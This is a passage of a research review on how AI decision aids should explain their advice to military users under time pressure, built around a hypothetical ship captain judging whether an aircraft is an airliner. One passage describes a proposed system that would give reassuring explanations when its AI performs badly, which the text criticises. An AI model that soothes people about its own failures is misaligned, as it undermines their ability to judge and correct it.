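| Basic display | 85% | 72% | 11.9 |
| Basic display and confidence | 87% | 72% | 11.4 |
| Reasoning and projected effects | 91% | 73% | 10.7 |
| Reasoning, projected effects and confidence | 91% | 73% | 10.7 |

The fuller display made people faster and made their workload feel lighter. Without confidence labels, they chose the better vehicle in about 82 per cent of missions with the basic display and about 87 per cent with the fuller one. The same people had scored 84 per cent in 20 practice missions without advice, so advice with few reasons seems to have helped them little. The improvement with the fuller display came almost entirely from accepting correct advice more often, and people were no better at catching the software's mistakes.

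One possible reason is how the mistakes appeared. When the software overlooked a patch of rain, the fuller display had no rain symbol above the bar, and people easily miss something that isn't there. In Mercado's experiment, the display showed the doubt explicitly, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an uncertain way. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. For the ship, it is a reason to write "cyber notice not included" rather than leave the captain to notice the gap.

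The confidence labels made no overall difference, although people clearly used them. When the label changed from "somewhat" to "highly" confident, acceptance of correct advice rose from 87 to 91 per cent, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 74 to 64 per cent. The labels affected how willing people were to agree but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Tatasciore and colleagues compare this with a 2006 study in which a confidence display did help pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the label alone never gave people a good reason to reject it. Case-by-case confidence is most useful when it can fall far enough to change what the person should do. On the ship, a fall from 90 to 50 per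 cent would change the right action, but a fall from 95 to 85 probably would not.

The students had no other tasks, and the most they could lose was a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Tatasciore and colleagues think confidence information might help more when people are busy with something else, as a ship's captain would be.

### Putting probability into words

Software can display a probability as "90 per cent", but officers mostly express probability in words, as do many intelligence reports. After the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, intelligence organizations adopted policies for expressing probability. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all of them chose a fixed list of terms, each tied to a numerical range. The US list has seven ranges, with two interchangeable sets of terms.

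| Probability | Term | Alternative | Probability of an airliner in the ship example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote | |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable | |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable | |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 50%, if the transponder reply is worthless |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable | 75%, if 30% of military aircraft would fake the code |
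| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable | 90%, before the cyber notice |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain | 99%, if the radar signals came from another aircraft |

After the notice, the probability of an airliner could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. That overlaps three of these ranges, so no single term fits. "Likely" is in the middle, but it would hide the possibility that the chance is only 50 per cent.

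Allies don't all use the same list of probability terms. On the NATO scale reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent and "highly likely" means more than 90. A US analyst would therefore call an 85 per cent probability "very likely", while an analyst who follows NATO's scale would call it "likely".

Readers disagree even more than the official lists do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50 per cent and another who takes it to mean at least 75. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people also underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, so "very unlikely to be military" may sound more dangerous than the analyst intended. Better terms would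 help a little. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built lists from what people understand by each term, and readers understood these lists better than the official US and British ones.

The simplest remedy is to put the number beside the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested readers of intelligence reports and found that numbers in the text greatly reduced differences in interpretation. It was hard to get readers to use the same numbers when they were in a separate table or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, even though both were easy to reach. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023) tested NATO's probability terms on 1,202 people. Readers came closer to the intended meaning with numerical ranges,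 alone or beside the words, than with words alone.

Wording can also suggest an action. "There is a chance it is military" encourages the captain to prepare for an attack, whereas "it is unlikely to be military" is reassuring, though both can describe a 20 per cent probability. The module should use one form consistently, such as always giving the probability that the aircraft is an airliner.

### Likelihood and confidence

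ODNI distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which is how well supported that judgement is, including the quality and number of the sources and the soundness of the logic. "Very likely an airliner" states a likelihood, and "each report comes from a single source" is a reason for limited confidence. To avoid confusion, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

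The rule has not ended the confusion between likelihood and confidence. The National Intelligence University, in a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, argues that the two are hard to separate because the same factors affect both. It gives the example of analysts who judge with "low confidence" that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen. This combination makes no sense, because people with poor evidence should not be almost certain. The university also notes that most analysis seems to default to "moderate" confidence, which tells the reader very little.

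The cyber notice weakens a source, which both lowers confidence and changes the likelihood. If the screen showed "likely" on one line and "low confidence" on the next, the captain could not tell whether "likely" already allowed for the fakery. It is clearer to give the likelihood as a range and explain in the next sentence why the range is wide. This keeps likelihood and confidence separate, as ODNI wants, without giving the captain a confidence grade to interpret.

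### What British officials asked for

The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of how to present AI-based intelligence to senior decision-makers. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups. They then gave 16 senior officials an invented election-security crisis, with output from a fictitious but plausible AI classifier.

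A few officials asked for technical detail, such as how developers had trained the model and how well it had performed before. They led the conversation, and others could not keep up, including one who "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". All the officials wanted more assurance than they would normally seek from other sources, and evidence they could understand to support the AI's output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why.

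Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered rationale, with a final assessment that anyone can follow and technical detail for those who ask. They also propose that analysts summarize error rates and the origin of the training data as the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine those two into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help analysts choose the standard probability term.

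A single rating would serve the captain badly when the notice arrives, although it is quick to read. It might fall from high to moderate without showing that the doubt concerns only the transponder, so the captain could start to distrust the radar as well. Hughes and colleagues studied strategic decisions and explicitly excluded tactical ones. Ministers can ask for an expert briefing before they decide, but the captain has four minutes, so the rationale has to provide what a briefing would.

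### The ship's rationale before and after the notice

Suppose the four minutes start at 14:00:00 and the first rationale appears 25 seconds later. Its figures come from the likelihood ratios of the reports.

> The aircraft is very likely an airliner (90 per cent). This estimate depends mainly on its civil transponder reply, without which the probability would be 50 per cent. Radar signals from the aircraft's direction point to a military aircraft. If they came from a second aircraft, the probability that the first is an airliner rises to 99 per cent. This assessment uses reports up to 14:00:00. A decision is needed by 14:04:00.

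These 59 words take about 15 seconds to read.

| Part of the text | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Very likely an airliner (90 per cent) | It answers the captain's question first, with a standard term and the number beside it |
| Depends mainly on the transponder reply; 50 per cent without it | A captain who then hears of faked replies knows what they affect and by how much |
| Radar signals from the aircraft's direction | This is the main evidence against, worded to allow for a second aircraft in the same direction |
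| 99 per cent if they came from a second aircraft | It gives the crew something to check and shows what they would gain |
| Uses reports up to 14:00:00 | The captain can see that anything later is not included |
| Decide by 14:04:00 | It states when the choice expires. A clock time stays correct however late the captain reads it, unlike "3 minutes left" |

The text omits the radar track, the weakest of the three reports. It also gives no confidence grade, because it states what the doubt is about. It includes a deadline but doesn't suggest what to do when that time arrives, because software that leaves the decision to a person should not imply a default. If the display were ranking responses, each might need its own expiry time, because an escort has to set off earlier than a radio call has to be made.

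The cyber notice arrives at 14:00:40, just as the captain finishes reading. The new rationale appears at 14:01:05.

> The chance that this is an airliner has changed from 90 per cent to between 50 and 90 per cent. Someone is faking transponder replies in this area, so this aircraft's reply may be worthless. Only one report, of radar signals, points to a military aircraft. The next step is to check whether a second aircraft sent those signals. If it did, this one is at least 92 per cent likely to be an airliner. This assessment uses reports up to 14:00:40, and the decision is due by 14:04:00.

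The rationale starts with "Changed" because the captain has just read a different answer and might otherwise take this for the same text. The old figure shows the size of the change. The second sentence gives the reason, and it says "may be" because the notice does not mention this aircraft. The next three sentences identify the only report that suggests a military aircraft, propose a check and show why the check is worth the time. If the signals belong to another aircraft, this one is very likely or almost certain to be an airliner, even if the transponder reply is worthless.

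The crew can act on the range and the proposed check in the time left. Some captains may find a range frustrating, but the midpoint, 70 per cent, would be a guess, even though it would look more decisive.

Both texts are first drafts, which a navy could test by showing them to crews for 15 seconds and then asking which report the answer depends on, what evidence counts against it and what to check next. If many crew members answer incorrectly, the wording needs to change, even if it is accurate.

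### A list of scores instead

Many explanation tools would produce something closer to this:

> CIVIL 0.90. Feature contributions: XPDR −0.40, TRACK −0.15, EMIT +0.09.

Every number is correct. Each score is the change in the probability of "military" when the software adds that report to the other two. The list is very short and needs no language model, which might distort it. An engineer who knows the system could make good use of the list.

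The captain would have to work out whether "0.90" is the probability of an airliner, the software's confidence in a label, or its past accuracy. The headline refers to a civilian aircraft but the scores refer to a military one, so the strongest evidence for the answer has a minus sign. The emissions report has the smallest score, though it changes the odds more than either of the others. Nothing shows that the reports conflict, what the crew could check, or how long they have.

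The list is even less helpful after the notice. If the transponder reply is worthless, the screen changes to "CIVIL 0.50" with scores of 0.00, −0.25 and +0.42. All four numbers have changed, two of them for reports the notice does not affect, and the captain still does not know why. One of the people Hughes and colleagues interviewed thought a report had gone wrong if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

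### What the operator, the analyst and the legal adviser need

Other people on the ship have different questions. According to construal-level theory in psychology, people think about distant things in general terms and close things in concrete detail. Designers of explanation displays for cockpits, control towers and airports have used the theory to arrange information in levels and decide what to show, when and for how long. On the ship, the operator works closest to the sensors and needs the most concrete information about them.

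| Role | Main question | What the display might show after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is my sensor working, and what should I check? | "Emissions receiver normal. Signal direction crosses two tracks. Label: military radar 0.6, weather radar 0.3." |
| Analyst | Does the assessment follow from the evidence? | "Starting odds of military 1:4. Ratios: track 1/3, transponder 1/9 to 1, emissions 12. Range assumes 10 to 90 per cent of military aircraft would send this code." |
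| Legal adviser | What doubt remains that the aircraft is civilian, and what can the crew still do about it? | "For civilian: course, speed and transponder reply (in doubt since 14:00:40). Not yet checked: second aircraft, radio contact. Captain shown new rationale at 14:01:05." |

The operator doesn't need the combined probability to find out whether a second aircraft sent the signals. Seeing that probability might bias the check, since someone who has just read "very likely an airliner" may look less carefully at the evidence against it.

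The analyst needs the assumptions, because those are the part an analyst can challenge. If a challenge leads an officer to change the starting odds, the captain's text should mention the change. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says it is still unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty figures that large AI models produce, and it is planning experiments on the question.

The legal adviser needs all the evidence that the aircraft is civilian, including the radar track that the captain's version leaves out. A weak report may not change the probability much, but it can still be a reason to doubt that the aircraft is military. The adviser also needs to know which checks the crew has not made, because the captain can still order them.

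All these displays should use the same fixed copy of the data and show when it was made. Otherwise the analyst might see the range of 50 to 90 per cent while the captain still sees 90, and they could spend part of the four minutes arguing about a difference that exists only because one screen updated later.

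## Time pressure and how much explanation to show

The ship's first rationale takes about 15 seconds to read if the captain reads every word. People with a deadline may skim the reasons or look only at the answer. Extra detail could then use up time without improving the decision, so the right amount depends on how deadlines affect people and how long they need for each kind of explanation.

### What a shorter deadline does

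Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used the vehicle task from the Australian experiment described earlier and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's choice. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A fuller display of the software's reasoning made them more accurate but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. A clear rationale should therefore help a hurried captain, though time pressure will still do some harm.

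A deadline can also change how much weight people give to the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image, along with example images and markings on the cells the AI had detected. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen.

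The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

$$w = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - I| + |F - A|}$$

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the person's final estimate. An expert who starts at 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate.

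| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that people relied on the AI too much. The countdown made their unaided estimates worse, so they had good reason to rely more on advice. The formula also counts any change of mind as reliance. If an expert moves from 40 to 30 when the AI's estimate is 60, the weight is 0.25, even though the expert has moved away from the advice. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would by itself raise the figure. A second analysis, which separately estimated the influence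 of people's own judgement and of the advice on the final answer, also found more weight on the advice under the countdown, so reliance probably did increase.

The last two rows of the table are more relevant to the ship. One kind of genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. Wrong advice pushed people across the threshold equally often with and without the countdown, but their judgements were further from the truth when they were hurried. That difference is tentative because each column has only 19 cases. Across the whole experiment, when people crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times, although their average error had fallen. The captain also has to choose between two categories, "civilian" and "military", so average accuracy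 could improve while more of the choices are wrong.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI's advice was right for half the reviews. One group saw only the advice, a second saw it with important words in the review highlighted, and a third saw it with a paragraph of reasons from ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent paragraph for the opposite answer. Everyone earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but for some reviews only if they answered within 30 seconds.

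The time limit lowered accuracy significantly. In the two groups with explanations, people also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the advice was right and kept fewer of their correct answers when it was wrong, though pressure was not a statistically significant predictor of either change. The threat of losing 80 cents for a wrong answer mostly made people worse at using advice, although Haduong and Smith had expected it to make them more careful. Higher stakes may therefore not stop a captain from misusing advice in the ways that people do in experiments where they have little to lose.

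The same people averaged 30 seconds per review without a time limit and 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. Some had to speed up to meet the limit, but many seem to have rushed more than necessary, perhaps because they could see a timer running. This is another reason to give the captain a clock time instead of an on-screen countdown.

People under pressure may also decide before they have heard everything. In about half of the decisions in Mastrianni and colleagues' emergency-medicine experiment, the 35 clinicians picked an answer after hearing the ambulance crew's report and the first vital signs, but before hearing the examination results. They later changed 11 per cent of their answers. They ran out of time in 8 of 816 decisions, so most of the early answers were not last-second guesses. Because every case had a time limit, the experiment can't show whether the clinicians would have waited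 longer without one.

The shortest limit comes from a Belgian experiment with a military population, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* (2025). Participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to allies, civilians and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds, with or without AI advice. The researchers hypothesized that the shorter limit would make people rely too much on the AI and would affect their moral choices. At the reading speed assumed for the captain, an operator can read only 16 words in 4 seconds, which is enough for a label and perhaps one reason. Operators have to learn anything else they need to know about the system in training.

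### How long explanations take

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people spend on different explanation formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, family background and finances. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The explanations presented the same information, how much each fact about the student counted, in different forms. The last column applies the measured time ratios to a final choice that would take four seconds without an explanation.

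| Form of the explanation | Time for the final choice, relative to no explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 s |
| Colours added to the table of facts | 1.9 | 8 s |
| Bar chart | 3.2 | 13 s |
| Text | 4.0 | 16 s |

The coloured table probably took the least time because people already knew where everything was. On the ship, the display could likewise mark the transponder reply on the map the captain is already watching, and use text only for what colour can't express, such as the reason for doubting the reply.

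People who spent longer on an explanation did not necessarily read all of it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people shown it did not follow the instruction. Even the fastest answers were about as accurate as the others, so people seem to have got what they needed from a glance. The researchers had first suspected that people were not taking the task seriously.

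The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone tested had already made the right choice and the AI suggested the same one. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it didn't. They apparently looked for reasons mainly when the two differed.

This is a problem for the ship's rationale. A captain who already thinks the aircraft is an airliner may read "very likely an airliner" and stop before the sentence about the transponder reply. The warning is most useful to this captain, who is about to accept an answer that rests on one doubtful report. Putting the warning in the same sentence as the answer would be safer: "Very likely an airliner (90 per cent), but only 50 per cent without its transponder reply."

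Explanations can also distract people from another job. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 30 people build a house in the video game Minecraft with a software-controlled teammate that fetched materials. The screen showed either no explanation of the teammate's behaviour, a short phrase about what it was doing, or a diagram of the rules it followed. The 17 players who had been faster at building a house alone, whom the researchers called experts, took longer with explanations than without them. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase but not with the diagram.

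In a separate test with 48 people, the diagram improved understanding as its designers intended, making people better at predicting what the teammate would do next. But it slowed the experts down, probably because they could already guess what a helpful teammate would do and didn't need the extra information. They were slower still when the screen also showed the teammate's estimate of what they were doing. Players nevertheless rated the teammate with the diagram as more intelligent and better to work with, so asking a crew which display they prefer may not reveal how much it slows them down.

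Experts and novices are harder to separate on a ship, because the captain may have spent years judging radar tracks but never have dealt with an alert about faked transponder replies. A single "expert" setting for the whole display would remove the explanations of both. It makes more sense to shorten explanations of what the captain knows well and keep the reasons for anything unusual.

### Who decides how much to show

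Engineers can set the amount of detail in advance or leave it to be decided during use.

| Rule | Who decides | How it could go wrong on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detail | The designers, before the ship sails | The text is too long in a rush and too short when there is time |
| Detail on request | The captain, by opening one item | The captain is too busy to open the item that matters |
| Detail chosen by the user | The captain, by setting a level for the display | A level that suited a quiet watch stays on in a crisis |
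| Detail adjusted by the system | Software, from an estimate of the captain's workload | The estimate is wrong, or the text changes while the captain is reading |

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, again using the vehicle task, in which participants worked with a basic display, a detailed one, and one that let them switch between the two. When they had the choice, they used the detailed version on 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often for missions that seemed difficult, but no more often when a wrong decision carried a higher risk. They were no more accurate with the switchable display than with either fixed one.

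The detailed display did not improve accuracy in these two studies either, although people decided faster with it. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with those from their earlier experiments on the same task, they found that fixed detail did improve accuracy, save time and make the work feel easier.

One likely reason more detail saved time here is that the display showed how each vehicle scored on each criterion, which people otherwise had to work out from the map. In Spillner's experiment, where more detail added a lot of time, participants had already made a choice when the explanation appeared, so it only gave them more to look at. For the ship, this suggests that the rationale should include only what the captain would otherwise have to work out. The probability without the transponder reply qualifies because few people could calculate it in their heads, but the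 name of the model that produced the assessment does not.

Letting professionals choose how an AI presented its answer had more favourable results in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. Participants counted things in images or documents, such as four-door cars in blurry satellite pictures. An AI gave them either a single number or a table of statistics from six models, from which they could work out the best estimate. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose between these formats, whichever they chose, and they disliked the AI less.

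The format itself made no difference to this benefit, so it may have come from a feeling of control that kept people engaged. If so, a captain could get it by setting up the display before the watch, without using any of the four minutes. This is speculation, and the vehicle studies found no such benefit from choice. Hood's more detailed format was also unusual as an explanation, because a table of model-fit statistics does not show an analyst which cars the software had counted.

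Offering detail on request works only if people ask for it. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, had 30 people control simulated drones while doing other tasks. An AI raised alerts for one of the tasks and offered basic explanations. As the workload rose, people relied more on the alerts and checked fewer of them, although many were false. Their use of the explanations changed only with the priority of the task the AI was helping with, not with workload.

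This is partly encouraging, since identifying an approaching aircraft would normally be a high priority. But the captain of the *Vincennes* was also fighting small boats at the time. A captain in that position might accept the assessment without opening any explanation, so a warning that could change the decision should be visible without pressing a button.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless recommends showing little explanation by default and giving more on request. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. Software could take over any task when it estimated that the pilot had too much to do. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which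 the software would take over. The report concludes that this panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and that pilots understood the situation better without it.

The report's table of averages does not fit this conclusion well. Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) was 0.76 and 0.83 in the two conditions with the panel, and 0.62 and 0.64 in the two without. Pilots also scored higher with the panel on questions about what would happen next. Their own ratings of workload hardly differed. Some other measures do support the conclusion, but the results are too mixed to justify hiding explanations from a busy crew. Vogl and colleagues recommend providing detail on request, but they did not test that arrangement.

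### Letting the software judge the workload

If software adjusted the level of detail automatically, the captain would not have to ask. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that reads brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements to estimate a person's workload, stress and emotion. It would change the length, timing and style of explanations to support "swift trust", the quick trust that people extend to a team they have only just joined. An overloaded person, for example, would get a short summary. The system is still only a design, and the researchers have not tested it with users.

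One practical difficulty with matching explanations to workload is measuring workload. Vogl and colleagues describe live readings from the body as noisy and different for each person, and they avoided using them to control their own system. Their software instead looked up a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, which was possible because they had designed all the tasks. A ship's crew does many things that no such list would include. If the captain is listening to a voice report, for example, the software may register a low workload and add text while the captain is busy.

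The more basic difficulty is the goal of restoring trust. Fernando and colleagues suggest that the system could do this by giving corrective or reassuring explanations when the AI performs badly. A correction would be useful, but reassurance would encourage the captain to rely on software that is failing. The system should aim for appropriate reliance, which sometimes means lowering trust.

Even a well-timed change of format may affect decisions. In a separate experiment, Hood asked people to decide which films to produce, based on posters and an AI's recommendations. They practised with recommendations given either in words ("likely") or in percentages, then kept the same format or switched to the other. People whom Hood had led to see themselves as non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed. The task had no right answers, so accepting more recommendations was not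 necessarily a mistake, but the result is a reason to keep the captain's display in the same format from training through to a crisis.

Vogl's experiment also compared software that took over a job without asking with software that suggested doing so and let the pilot decide. Pilots understood the situation much better when they decided, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on comprehension compared with 0.57 to 0.70. Part of the gap may be because one question asked which jobs the software had handled, which is easier to remember for a pilot who approved each change. The experiment reassigned whole jobs rather than changing how much explanation was shown, but a captain could similarly lose track if lines of explanation appeared and disappeared without warning.

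### Advice before or after a first judgement

The timing of the advice matters as well as its length. The captain could see the software's assessment at once, or form a view from the reports first and then compare the two.

Mastrianni and colleagues review earlier experiments that suggest people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. In one, people saw an AI's prediction first, and with less time they were less able to move away from it when it was wrong. In another, people made their own judgement first, and with less time they were less likely to switch to the AI's. A third found that under time pressure, people answered faster when advice came before their first judgement than when it came afterwards, with similar accuracy. None of these participants were experts in the task.

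The emergency clinicians were experts, and their answers show the same persistence. Mastrianni and colleagues give counts that let readers calculate how often a recommendation changed an answer the clinicians had already chosen.

| Situation when the recommendation appeared | Cases | Changed to the recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, correct recommendation | 66 | 15 (23%) |
| Correct answer, wrong recommendation | 31 | 2 (6%) |

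The clinicians almost never changed a correct answer because of bad advice, but they also kept most of their wrong answers despite good advice. Spillner's participants, who had no deadline and no expertise, changed their minds more readily. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched 48 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. The longer they had spent on the first choice, the less likely they were to switch.

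Asking people for a first judgement therefore protects against the software's mistakes but also preserves their own. It suits situations where people have good information and the software may not. On the *Vincennes*, the crew kept an early, mistaken "F-14" label despite several pieces of evidence against it, so making them commit to a view even earlier would hardly have helped.

The ship's system takes 25 seconds to produce its assessment and explanation, which allows a compromise. The captain could use that time to look at the radar track, transponder reply and emissions report without having to enter an answer. This would add no delay, and the captain may find it easier to change a view they have not announced, though none of these experiments tested that. The remaining danger is that a captain whose first impression is "airliner" will probably skim the reasons if the software agrees,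 as Spillner's participants did.

### A display rule for the four minutes

A simple rule for the ship could have four parts:

1. From 14:00:00, show the three reports and their sources, with no assessment.
2. At 14:00:25, add the short rationale, always in the same layout, with the main doubt in the first sentence.
3. Replace the rationale only when new information could move the probability into a different standard range, such as from "very likely" to "likely", and begin with what has changed.
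4. Keep all other detail one touch away, but offer only items that the captain can read in a quarter of the time left.

The third part covers the cyber notice, so the new rationale appears at 14:01:05 without the captain asking for it. The captain finishes reading its 89 words at about 14:01:27, with 153 seconds left. The fourth part then allows items that take up to 38 seconds to read, or about 150 words. With one minute left, the limit falls to 15 seconds, or 60 words. The 400-word rationale would take 100 seconds, which exceeds the limit even at the start. The fraction is only a starting point, which a navy would have to adjust after watching crews use it.

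This rule uses the clock and the calculated probability, which the system already has, so there is no need to guess from the captain's heartbeat how busy or stressed they are. It also behaves the same way every time, so a crew can learn it in training.

Its third part is the weakest, because the software has to recognize that a notice matters. Suppose an officer enters the wrong area for the cyber notice, or the notice arrives as ordinary text that the software can't connect to transponder replies. The probability then stays at 90 per cent, with the same rationale. The captain, who already thinks the aircraft is an airliner, has no reason to open the details and may take the unchanged screen as a sign that nothing has happened.

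A line like the one in the fallback template, "One notice received at 14:00:40, not included," would reduce this risk. Ordinary code can produce it by comparing the messages received with the messages used, without interpreting their content. The captain can read it in about two seconds and know to ask someone what the notice says. It would not help if the warning came by voice and nobody entered it into the system.

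## Whether explanations help military users judge AI advice

A display can show a captain the right reasons for an AI's advice, on time, without improving any decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people make with and without them, and the result depends on what they measure.

### Acceptance, trust and accuracy

Suppose an officer identifies 100 aircraft, first alone and then with advice from software. The officer alone and the software alone are each right 70 times. They agree on 60 aircraft, including 10 that both get wrong. They disagree on the other 40, where each is right 20 times. The table compares the officer's final answers without explanations and with two hypothetical kinds of explanation.

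| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (out of 20) | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Held out against wrong advice (out of 20) | 14 | 8 | 18 |
| Final answers that match the advice | 76 | 88 | 76 |
| Correct final answers | 74 | 74 | 82 |

Explanation A makes the officer accept more advice, but accuracy stays the same because the officer makes six more switches to right answers and six more to wrong ones. Explanation B adds eight correct answers without changing acceptance. A navy that measured acceptance would therefore choose A. If it measured only accuracy, it would think A harmless, even though the officer now follows most of the software's mistakes and would do badly if an enemy caused more of them.

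Two rates bring out the difference:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{hold-out rate} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

The switch rate is how often users who start with a wrong answer change to the AI's correct one. The hold-out rate is how often users who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, calls these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Explanation A raises the switch rate from 50 to 80 per cent but lowers the hold-out rate from 70 to 40 per cent. Explanation B raises the switch rate to 70 per cent and the hold-out rate to 90 per cent.

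Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. Much of what researchers know about soldiers and AI concerns attitudes. For example, Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that American troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight conditions. That finding does not show whether they would spot a wrong answer.

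The rates have weaknesses too. They leave out the 10 aircraft that the officer and the software both get wrong, though a good rationale might correct some of them. For example, a captain may already believe an aircraft is an airliner when the software labels it "very likely an airliner", but both are wrong if the transponder reply is fake. The rates also require a first answer, which a busy captain would not normally give, and giving one makes people more likely to stick to it.

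### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which researchers tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid's interface and functions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan for participants to assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

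Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes experiments he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when human officers, rather than software, had supplied the intelligence, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although legal and ethical writers often assume that people will approve whatever an AI system suggests. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

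The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the extra detail as "explainable AI" features and credits them with "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The features may have had that effect, but the fact that the gap closed doesn't prove it.

Suppose the evidence justifies 60 of 100 proposed strikes. People approve 60 when the information comes from officers and 50 when the same information comes from software. With more detail, they approve 60 in both cases. If the ten extra approvals are all justified, the detail has improved people's judgement, but if none is, it has led them to approve ten strikes they should have refused. The gap in approvals between officers and software closes either way, and it would also close if the detail made people more doubtful of the officers' information, so that approvals fell to 50 for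 both.

The approval rate for intelligence from human officers is a doubtful standard, because people may trust officers too readily. To show that the detail improves judgement, the experiment would need to include some strikes that the evidence supports and some that it does not. The detail would then have to raise approval of the first group or lower approval of the second. The published summaries report how willing people were to approve strikes, but do not separate correct approvals from incorrect ones.

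A reader commented under Schneier's post that the detail, three items of source data for each strike, appeared only in the second experiment. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see it, and those in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues used a task with right answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random and included no explanations.

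The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

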